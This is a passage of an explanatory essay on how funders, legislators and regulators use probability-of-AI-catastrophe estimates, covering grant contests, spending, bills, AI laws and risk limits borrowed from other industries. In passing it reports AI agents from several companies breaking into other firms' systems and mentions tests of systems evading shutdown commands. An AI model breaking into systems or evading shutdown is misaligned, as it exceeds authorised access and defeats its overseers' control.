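Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit it was a mistake. He therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some entries and award money to any that the fund had wrongly passed over. Nobody found out how well this would work, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about seven weeks after the announcement. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

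### Open Philanthropy's contest

A few months later, Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller contest, offering $225,000 for six essays. It asked almost the same questions: how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control was if AGI arrived by 2070. The contest set no thresholds that a probability had to cross. An essay could win by changing a judge's central estimate, by changing how the judge spread probability around that estimate, or by clarifying what to research next. It could therefore win with an argument about ranges, which the earlier prize had handled badly.

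The judges' own probabilities of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%, a wider range than the 7% to 35% within which Beckstead expected no significant change in the Future Fund's thinking. If his limits were about right, some of Open Philanthropy's judges should have disagreed strongly about how much to spend on AI. The panel included global health staff, who may have had little say over AI grants, but the organisation was evidently able to make such grants without agreeing on a probability.

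Most of the winning essays gave reasons to expect less danger or slower progress. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists the winners, chosen from 135 entries. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for arguing that financial market prices did not reflect an expectation of transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for disputing an argument, based on human evolution, that AI abilities will suddenly outpace alignment. David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that deceptive AI is less than 1% likely by default. Alex Bates, whose 1.6% estimate first appeared in a Future Fund entry, won a third prize.

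Schukraft warned that the judges sometimes rewarded clear arguments for views they rejected. He reported no change in any judge's probability or in any grant. The contest shows that a funder was willing to pay for criticism, but a cancelled or enlarged programme would be stronger evidence that funders use the estimates.

### Karnofsky's 10% to 90%

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had already discussed the risk without choosing a number. His essay *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022) concerns an imaginary company that is about to build transformative AI in a world much like that of 2022. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that situation below 10% or above 90%.

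Karnofsky saw reasons for both optimism and pessimism. There were few leading companies, and if all of them invested heavily in safety and accepted long delays, which he thought possible, he saw more than one path to a low risk. But a single careless company could ruin this, and even careful ones might fail if their systems became far more capable than the people and machines supervising them. He also rejected both usual starting assumptions, that many things must fail for a disaster to happen and that many things must go right to avoid one. He thought he could learn things that would make him very optimistic or very pessimistic.

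In a later essay, *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky argued that extra effort is most valuable if events could go many different ways, because humanity isn't "stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve".

If the chance of success, s, rises with effort along a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the gain from a little more effort is proportional to s(1 − s). That is 0.25 when s is 50%, and 0.09 when s is 10% or 90%. So anywhere in Karnofsky's range, the same extra effort raises the chance of success by a similar amount, to within a factor of three, and a funder loses little by not settling on an exact probability.

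This works only because Karnofsky's range excludes the low estimates. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, the gain is about 250 times smaller than at 50%. Nobody knows whether safety work follows such a curve. Karnofsky also assumed that transformative AI would arrive soon, so someone who thought it was a century away could accept his 10% minimum and still have a much lower P(doom).

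He seems to have stayed near the middle of the range. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him after he moved to Anthropic, summarises his view as roughly 50/50 odds of things going well even if people remain reckless.

### Dividing the money

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long divided its money between "worldviews", or sets of moral and factual assumptions that favour different kinds of giving. Its *Worldview Diversification* names four, which respectively prioritise measurable improvements in human health and wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and a moral concern that includes animals.

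The main argument for dividing the money is moral. There may be no common unit for comparing the value of preventing extinction with the value of sparing chickens from cages, so Coefficient Giving supports each worldview according to how credible it seems overall. A second argument is that the best opportunities in any one area run out. The organisation admits that a funder who knew which worldview was right should put all its money into that one, as an investor would with a share that was certain to outperform.

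An invented example shows how the second argument applies when P(doom) is uncertain. Suppose a funder has $1 billion to divide between AI safety and global health, and for each cause, every doubling of spending does as much good as the last. Assume also that the good done by AI safety grants is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, and that an even split is best if that probability is 10%. The best share for AI safety is then 9% if the probability is 1%, and 83% if it is 50%.

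| AI safety's share | Equivalent budget at 1% | Equivalent budget at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | $1,000 million | $210 million |
| 50% | $680 million | $780 million |
| 83% | $260 million | $1,000 million |

The equivalent budget is the amount that would do the same good if the funder knew the probability and divided the money perfectly. An even split wastes at most about a third of the budget, while choosing the wrong extreme wastes about three-quarters or more. A funder can compromise this way because grants are divisible, but a government usually can't partly adopt a ban.

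Funders can also avoid settling on a number by looking for grants that are worthwhile across the whole range of estimates. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes spreading bets and supporting work that seems "robustly good across many different futures". Finding such grants is harder for a charity than for a government, because a charity has to compare each grant with the best other use of the money as well as with its cost.

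With the $4,000 trillion loss assumed earlier and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, $1 billion of grants is worth its cost if it removes 0.025% of the risk. But if the funder's other grants produce $1,000 of benefit per dollar, the AI grants would have to remove 25% of the risk to be equally good at a probability of 0.1%, or 0.25% at a probability of 10%. A multiplier of 1,000 is plausible, since Coefficient recently lowered its bar for grants from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026).

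Worldview diversification partly removes this obstacle, since grants from money set aside for catastrophic risks don't have to score higher than malaria prevention on a common scale. But Coefficient Giving still has to decide how much to set aside, and it says it has no precise formula for that. Its judgment of how credible each worldview is could be as hard to defend as a P(doom), and it publishes no numbers for outsiders to check. AI safety also competes with pandemic prevention for the catastrophic-risk money, so the probability of an AI catastrophe still matters there.

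### Why spending rose

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown quickly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports spending of $168 million on technical safety, security and building the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

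Emily Oehlsen, who leads this work, considers it urgent because she and many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did before. Another reason is that she expects a wave of new donations and wants safety organisations to be large enough to use them well. She gives no probability of catastrophe, and thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took a long time to arrive.

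Berger's account in the Coefficient Giving letter is similar. He at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed, and for several years he half-expected progress to slow. He was impressed that people with short timelines had made better predictions than he had. He attributes the rise in technical safety grants, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, partly to better AI systems, which made safety experiments more productive. If each dollar removes more risk, that could justify more spending even if the total risk had stayed the same.

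There is good evidence that forecasts of AI progress affected these budgets, but very little that estimates of catastrophe did. These estimates probably mattered earlier, when the organisation was deciding whether to work on AI at all, since few donors would spend $1 billion on a danger they thought had a one in ten million chance of happening. Once the estimated probability was clearly above some low level, the timing of AI and the supply of good projects seem to have affected spending more than whether the estimate was 5% or 50%.

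Other causes have continued to receive attention. The $1 billion for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, came in July 2026, after AI grants had been growing fast for most of a year. One would expect this from a funder that divides its money between worldviews, but not from one that had multiplied P(doom) by the value of all future generations.

### Who pays for the forecasts

Funders also pay for research that could narrow the range. In December 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, which had just finished its tournament. Schukraft says none of Open Philanthropy's money had gone specifically to the tournament. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave the institute a $75,000 prize for the results, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI. More recently, Coefficient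 Giving approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

These grants give the funder a stake in the results. A convincing finding that the risk was negligible would undermine a programme that now spends over $1 billion a year, and researchers who hope for another grant may know this. Open Philanthropy also employed Carlsmith when he wrote the report that Beckstead relied on, and its staff recommended many of the participants in the adversarial collaboration who were concerned about AI risk. Readers who find the same concern in all these sources might mistake it for independent confirmation.

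The results so far don't suggest that funding pushed the estimates up. Open Philanthropy paid extra for the superforecasters' estimates, which were far lower than those of its judges. Bias is more likely in the choice of questions. A funder that already works on AI catastrophe has an obvious reason to ask how probable it is, but less reason to ask whether its own grants reduce that probability.

The shortage of other funders makes this harder to correct. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives rough estimates of expected giving for 2026, with $1 billion from Coefficient Giving out of about $1.8 billion from all the funders with a figure. The third largest funder, at $250 million, is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. If it paid for risk forecasts, it would have the opposite interest, because a finding of high risk could lead to restrictions that reduce the value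 of its shares.

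## How governments and legislators have used the estimates

The Future Fund said in advance how far its probability would have to move before it changed its plans. Governments seem to have published nothing comparable for AI, but officials do mention P(doom) figures, and they can use them in three ways. They can cite a figure as a sign that knowledgeable people are worried. They can use it in a calculation, such as a comparison of a policy's cost with the loss it would prevent. They can also quote it to support a position they already hold. If the figure had been ten times lower, the sign of worry would have been weaker and the calculation might have come out differently, but an official who only wanted support would have quoted another expert.

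In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave her P(doom) as 15% in a podcast interview and presented it as techno-optimism. The figure is optimistic only compared with the higher estimates then circulating in the technology industry. The commission enforces competition and consumer protection law, which does not require an estimate of the chance of extinction. If she had used 15% in a calculation, the risk from AI would have far outweighed every other danger her agency dealt with.

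Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI the same year, including one on doomsday scenarios. There is no public transcript, so the official record doesn't show whether senators asked the guests for their P(doom). The bipartisan roadmap that Schumer and three other senators published in May 2024 gives no probability of catastrophe.

### Hinton's estimate in a Senate bill

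Senator Bernie Sanders cited expert concern about AI, but no numerical estimate, when he announced that he would introduce a bill to stop the construction of new data centres. In a speech to the Senate on February 25, 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), he said that many experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, saw "a real chance" of humans losing control to AI. His other reasons for the bill were lost jobs, children's use of AI companions, and the electricity and water that data centres consume.

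A March draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes Hinton as giving AI a "10 to 20 percent chance" of wiping us out. The quotation is the ninth of ten warnings, six of which concern jobs. If the bill passed, Congress would formally find that experts had issued such warnings, but not that the risk is 10% to 20%.

Sanders's moratorium doesn't depend on Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% either. It would end when Congress had passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the industry's gains with workers, and protect households from higher electricity bills, among other conditions. Those terms would stay the same if Hinton changed his estimate to 1% or 50%. Sanders had already announced the policy without a number, so the estimate looks like support for a position he already held. He also quoted it on X while promoting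 the bill, according to the Kashmir Reader.

This is not improper, since a bill's findings usually list whatever supports the bill, and legislators should hear Hinton's opinion. But a P(doom) in a bill is not evidence that anyone has weighed the risk against the policy's drawbacks.

Another proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would try to measure risk through a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal sponsored the bill, which had not become law by February 2026. According to LegisTrack's summary, the programme would report on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents and give Congress data for deciding what to regulate. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The tests could measure frequencies, such as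 how often a system evades a shutdown command in a trial, but estimating the probability of extinction would still require somebody to judge how often such evasions would lead to disaster outside the laboratory.

### The response to Evan Hubinger

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed, saying "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (*More US lawmakers seek new AI rules*, Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

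Journalists soon changed the estimate in small ways. CBS News kept "more than 10%" in its headline, but *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped "more than", which turned a minimum into a best guess. Maxwell also reported that Hubinger considered current risks low. Maxwell presented the 10% as the chance of disaster without proper safeguards, a condition that Hubinger's sentence did not include. If Hubinger meant to include it, his overall estimate could be well below 10%, because developers might adopt the safeguards.

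In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity, a phrase that would also fit an estimate of one in a billion. The article's chart showed the 21.5% figure from the MIT and Queensland Delphi study, whose definition of catastrophe includes $100 billion in losses with no deaths, so a reader who took it as an estimate of extinction would have been badly misled. Scribner did warn that no scientific method can determine the odds.

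Members of Congress reacted within days. Democratic senator Mark Kelly said Washington needed to wake up, and Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. Dozens of members, mostly Democrats, wanted urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Their proposals included a select committee and a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, according to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). The speakers were to be Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had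 investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face.

Other officials were unmoved. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction, but did worry about what would happen if the United States lost its lead over China. He and Hubinger therefore disagree partly about the consequences of slowing down, and a different P(doom) wouldn't resolve that part. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as fear of data centres and change. His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, which gave him a reason to discount what the company's staff said.

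One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. Such a listener may hear out someone who says 1% and dismiss someone who says 50%, even if both have the same evidence. Experts who know this have a reason to lower their estimates when they talk to politicians, so the figures officials hear may depend more on what the experts thought would sound reasonable than on the danger itself.

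The complaint that Hubinger's figure sounds more authoritative than it is matters less when the figure serves as a warning than when it is used in a calculation, because people ordinarily judge a warning partly by who gives it and what they stand to lose. Coxon gave up his shares in a company that was about to go public, which is better evidence that he is sincere than any percentage, though it is not evidence that he is right. Shendruk suspects that talk of extinction serves the industry by drawing attention away from present harms. Hubinger's employer might gain from seeming to build something so powerful, but the warnings also increased pressure for rules that could restrict its work.

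### Did any policy follow from the number?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence on September 23, two weeks after Hubinger's post, but they had already announced it on September 3, so the post did not lead them to propose it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders' office, gives no probability of catastrophe. It bases the case for a ban on recent incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems, and on the companies' earlier promises to pause if they could not make their models safe.

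The bill's definitions don't use a probability either. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new federal regulator had set rules. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

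Several AI company employees who endorsed the bill came closer to giving estimates. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. That might mean a probability above 50%, or only that catastrophe is likelier than any other single outcome he considered. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cerón Uribe's argument applies at almost any probability that isn't tiny, so a legislator can't use it to tell whether a permanent ban is better than a temporary one.

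AI companies also changed their public positions. Ronacher (2026) notes in *P(doom)* that after the remark went viral, Dario Amodei published an essay on pacing AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon said they wanted to do the same. Hubinger's figure may have contributed, but the agents' break-ins had already been in the news for weeks, so we can't tell from the timing how much effect each had.

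Even the signal had a limited effect on the leaders of Congress. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* says that a 10% estimate over a few decades would obviously be high enough to make AI a top priority for society. Hubinger had given at least 10% for a single decade. With four working days left in the House before the November election, Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of them on a bill about data centres, and there was no sign of a wider effort on AI. Either the leaders didn't believe the figure, or they didn't use probabilities to set priorities the way the essay assumes.

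Governments and legislators have therefore often used the estimates as signals and sometimes to support existing positions. The record contains no clear case of a legislator putting a P(doom) into a calculation and acting on the result. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a government must be able to explain its probabilities applies mostly to such calculations, which governments have yet to attempt. Their worry that numbers lend false authority is more relevant, because a figure in a list of findings can impress people even if nothing depends on it.

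### How official assessments describe the disagreement

Governments also commission their own assessments, which mostly describe the disagreement in words. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest there is to an official scientific consensus on AI risk. Its first full edition, in January 2025, said that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but was severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition concluded, as Scribner reports, that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. It discusses what abilities systems would need to do so and how AI progress might slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, but gives no probability of its own for a catastrophe.

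Describing the risk in words instead of numbers makes it easier for a large international group to agree on a text, and it avoids making a guess look like a measurement. But "experts disagree" is true whether the estimates run from 0.001% to 0.1% or from 10% to 90%. The group could have published the spread of answers to a well-defined question without endorsing any of them, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for its panel.

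Before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, the British government published a discussion paper on frontier AI. It said there wasn't enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, but that many experts considered this very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it. A companion paper described five scenarios for AI in 2030, which were meant as planning aids, not forecasts. Officials can use the scenarios to check whether a policy would work in different futures, but not to decide how much to spend on preparing for each one.

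British officials estimate the likelihood of other disasters. The 2023 National Risk Register sorts acute risks, such as pandemics, into five bands of likelihood, usually over five years: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. It lists AI among chronic risks, which it does not score.

If officials had scored a global catastrophe from AI anyway, the 2026 expert panel's median of 0.3% by 2030 would have put it in the second band. Hubinger's 10% within a decade, spread evenly, comes to about 5% over five years, which is on the line between the third and fourth bands. Nearly all the sceptics' estimates would fall in the lowest band. This grouping would hide most of the orders of magnitude between the published estimates, which would usually do no harm. However, the lowest band would hide the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%, which determined whether the hypothetical $10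 billion safety programme was worth its cost.

### What AI laws define

The laws that governments have passed specify how severe a harm must be but not how probable. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing these risks, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model is capable enough to pose one.

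New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Neither the legislature's version nor California's law, which refers to "material" risk, sets a probability above which a risk qualifies.

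The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but sets no limit on that probability. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models may sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories estimate both the probability and the severity of a harm, and may express the estimate as a range of percentages or as a label such as "moderate". They then judge the risk against acceptance criteria they have written themselves, subject to the EU AI Office's oversight.

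Laws written this way let two legislators who put extinction at 0.01% and 50% vote for the same duty to assess and report, because they don't have to agree on a probability first. The laws also cover much smaller harms than the P(doom) debate does. The panel's global catastrophe involves about 16 million times as many deaths as California's minimum of 50, and people who disagree widely about the probability of the larger event can still roughly agree about the smaller one.

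But the disagreement still affects how the law is applied. A developer that considers loss of control almost impossible can honestly report that the risk is immaterial, while a rival with the same model and test results can honestly report the opposite. The law gives a regulator little basis for challenging either report, beyond asking whether the companies followed their own plans. Independent auditors might help, and California enacted rules for auditors of AI products in September 2026, according to The Korea Daily. Auditors can check whether a company did the tests it promised, but they can't estimate the probability of catastrophe any better than anyone else.

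### Limits on risk in older industries

Regulators in some older industries use numerical limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk has to reduce it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

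We can convert AI estimates to the same unit by spreading each one evenly over the period it covers. In the table, we assume that extinction kills everyone and that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, the minimum in the panel's definition.

| Estimate | Yearly risk of death for each person | Multiple of the 1 in 10,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, above 10% within a decade | at least 1 in 95 | at least 105 |
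| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 4 |
| Expert panel of 2026, 5% by 2100 | at least 1 in 15,000 | at least 0.7 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| Thorstad, 0.00002% by 2070 | 1 in 250 million | 0.00004 |

Under these rules, the risk Hubinger estimates would be intolerable even for workers, who are paid for the risks they take, and the AI experts' median would be intolerable for the public. The superforecasters' median, usually cited as a reason not to worry, is about 50 times the level considered broadly acceptable. The rules would require AI companies to keep reducing a risk of that size, or any risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. Only someone whose estimate was near Thorstad's end of the range could say that nothing need be done. People whose estimates differ by two orders of magnitude could therefore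 agree that companies must keep reducing the risk, though they might still disagree about how much spending is disproportionate.

The comparison has limits. The Health and Safety Executive developed these figures for hazards such as chemical plants, where engineers can study past accidents and test parts, and nobody has applied them to AI extinction. The figures also describe the risk to one person. A yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 might mean that separate accidents kill a steady number of people each year, or that a single event kills everyone after centuries without deaths. Most people would consider the second case much worse.

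Under a separate guideline for accidents that kill many people at once, the executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that many risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", but it doesn't name one. The British guideline supports this claim, since 10% over five years is about 2% a year, or 100 times the limit. However, unlike the Delphi study's figures, the guideline covers only one site and counts only deaths.

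Some versions of this guideline lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 500 people must be ten times rarer than one that kills 50. Extending this rule to 800 million deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 80 billion a year. Thorstad's estimate, one of the lowest published, would exceed that limit by a factor of more than 300. Nobody designed the rule for death tolls that large, and a limit so low that no one's estimate could meet it would forbid many technologies besides AI.

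So the superforecasters' median passes the limit for an individual's risk, but even Thorstad's estimate fails the extended limit for mass deaths. A government that wanted a numerical limit for AI would first have to decide how much worse it is for people to die together than separately. It would also have to decide who must prove that a system meets the limit. An aircraft maker can support a claim about rare failures with component tests and millions of flight hours, but an AI company asked to show a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year could at present offer little except someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

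## Whether wide ranges license any policy

Whatever limit a government sets for the risk from AI, it can probably find one published estimate above the limit and another below it. This has led to a charge against wide ranges, which has four steps:

1. The range includes the decision thresholds of rival policies.
2. No agreed rule picks one point within the range.
3. People therefore pick the point that suits the policy they already want.
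4. So the range rules nothing out, and only makes every policy look better supported than it is.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal comes close to this conclusion, calling the estimates "more likely to confuse than to elucidate". If titotal is right, an interval wide enough to reflect the uncertainty is no better as a guide to policy than no estimate at all.

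### Thresholds and rules

Whether the range includes a threshold depends on the policy. In the invented example, the advisers' range included the 2.5% threshold for halting AI development but not the 0.025% threshold for the $10 billion safety programme. Real estimates give a similar result if we keep the example's costs and losses. The middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave between 0.25% and 12% for extinction by 2100, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Supporters and opponents of the halt could each cite an expert from that group. An opponent of the programme would need an estimate less than a tenth of the lowest in that group.

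Very low estimates of extinction risk are easy to find, and titotal explains why. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania can rule out anything below about ten thousand or above about a billion, which leaves a range of five orders of magnitude. The probability of extinction has no natural lower bound above zero, so a guess can be too low by any factor. A government that counts every published estimate will therefore find one below almost any threshold.

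High estimates need reasons too. titotal imagines a friend who knows little about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of erupting within 50 years, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%. If a government asked for the reasons behind the highest and lowest estimates, it might get a narrower range that included fewer thresholds.

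There is no agreed rule for picking a point within the range. Pooling the same five estimates under different rules gave results from 2% to almost 25%. But a government doesn't need everyone to agree on a rule. It could adopt one before it knows which policy the rule will favour, and then keep to it. Whether officials would do so depends on how strongly people are drawn to whichever end of a range suits them.

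### How people read a range

There is good evidence that people read ranges in line with what they already think. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which participants saw a numerical range and said which values in it they thought were likely. The topics included climate change and US gun laws, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

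One of the ranges surrounded a forecast of the rise in global temperature. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people who were more accepting of climate change tended to think the middle or higher values were likelier, while those who were less accepting tended to think the lower values were likelier or that all values were equally likely. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' skill with numbers and general reasoning ability.

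People's tendency to interpret a range to fit their existing views weakened when a graph showed them the correct distribution, and in one case it disappeared, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Geoffrey Hinton's "10% to 20%" comes with no such graph. Nobody knows the correct distribution for AI catastrophe, but an institute can plot how many forecasters gave each answer, which would at least keep readers from mistaking a rare opinion for a common one. Clearer displays may not be enough, though. In *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, number lines helped people read policy data more accurately than tables did, but participants still read data more accurately when it supported their politics.

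Some people fix on one end of a range for reasons other than self-interest. In an early study by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, participants read that a chemical in drinking water had a one in a million chance of causing cancer, and that the true risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct. They had nothing obvious to gain from a higher risk, so fear or distrust of officials seems a better explanation.

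The temptation is probably greater when someone else bears the risk. In Haisley and Weber (2010), *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, one player divided money between themselves and a recipient, choosing either a fairly equal split or a less generous one in which the recipient's payment also depended on a lottery. The lottery had a 50% chance of paying out, but only some players knew this. Those who didn't know chose the less generous split more often and overestimated what the recipient would get. An earlier version of the paper reports that they overestimated even when the experimenters paid them for accuracy.

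An AI company deciding how much risk to impose on the public is in a similar position, though far more is at stake and its own staff are among those at risk. In the experiment, the extra unfairness disappeared when the researchers held players to the attitude towards unknown odds that they had shown earlier, when they had no reason to favour either answer. This suggests that a government could limit the problem by fixing its decision rule in advance.

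Officials can also respond sensibly to uncertainty. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. In one experiment, 308 of them divided money among cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that Vivalt and Coville would carry out one randomly chosen person's allocation. Each person first saw results from studies of cash transfers, with intervals of either two or five percentage points on each side of the estimate. Those who saw the wider intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research.

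A wide interval therefore pushed these people in a particular direction, the one we would hope for. In a separate test of how they revised their beliefs, they still seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the intervals, though this result was often not statistically significant. They also gave more weight to good news than to bad. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies a typical participant's own 95% interval would be 31% narrower than it should be.

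The policymakers among them were no more biased than the researchers, but presumably few of them had much reason to want a particular answer about cash transfers. A senator who has already announced a ban on superintelligence has a reason to want a high P(doom), so the climate and gun-law studies are probably a better guide to how politicians will read AI estimates.

People can also quote only one end of a range. The European guidance describes experiments by Sigrid Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen in which "more than x%" drew people's attention to the event happening and "less than x%" drew it to the event not happening. Most people also assumed that the true figure was close to the stated limit. Someone who knows that the estimates run from 10% to 30% can therefore truthfully say "more than 10%" or "less than 30%", depending on the effect they want.

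Forecasters have a self-interested reason to give wide ranges. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) found that people who judged a mock intelligence forecast in hindsight blamed the forecaster less, and considered the source more credible, if the forecast was a range. This is partly fair, since a range admits uncertainty, but it also means that a forecaster who says "1% to 50%" takes little risk with their reputation.

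### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon shows what can happen when officials have to choose one value from a wide range. It is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used it to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. A rule that prevents a million tonnes of emissions has a climate benefit of $50 million at $50 a tonne, but $1 million at $1 a tonne.

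Economists calculate the figure with models that link emissions to temperature, temperature to economic damage, and future damage to its value today. The Obama administration averaged the results of three such models, DICE, FUND and PAGE. The table gives official values for a tonne emitted in 2020, in roughly 2020 dollars.

| Source | Value per tonne | Whose losses count | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
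| Obama administration | about $50 | the world's | 3% |
| First Trump administration | $7 | America's | 3% |
| First Trump administration | $1 | America's | 7% |
| Biden administration, 2021 | $51 | the world's | 3% |
| Biden administration's environmental agency, 2023 | $190 | the world's | 2% |

US government estimates of the social cost of carbon have differed by a factor of 190, more than two orders of magnitude. In 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to stop using the figure unless the law required it.

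The first Trump administration used the same three models as the Obama administration to estimate the social cost of carbon. It cut the estimate from about $50 to $7 by leaving out harm to other countries, and then to $1 by raising the discount rate from 3% to 7%. The discount rate matters so much because most of the damage is far in the future. A loss of $100 a century from now is worth $5.20 today at 3%, but about 12 cents at 7%.

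The rise under Biden had two main causes. With a discount rate of 2.5%, the 2021 value would have been $76 instead of $51. The 2023 method, which used newer research on climate damage, gave $120 at about the same rate and $190 at 2%. So the new research raised the value by a factor of about 1.6, and lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% raised it by a factor of about 2.4. (The split is rough, because the newer method lets the discount rate change over time.)

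Some of these changes had good reasons. Interest rates had fallen for decades, which supported a lower discount rate, and whether to count harm to foreigners is a moral question on which voters differ. But each administration's choices moved the figure in the direction that suited its climate policy, as we would expect if the charge were true.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks the models have a more basic problem than the discount rate. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he argues that the equations linking high temperatures to economic losses have almost no theory or data behind them, and that the models give a false impression of knowledge. In a later paper, he adds that modellers have so much freedom in choosing equations and inputs that they can get almost any result they want and make a personal opinion look like science.

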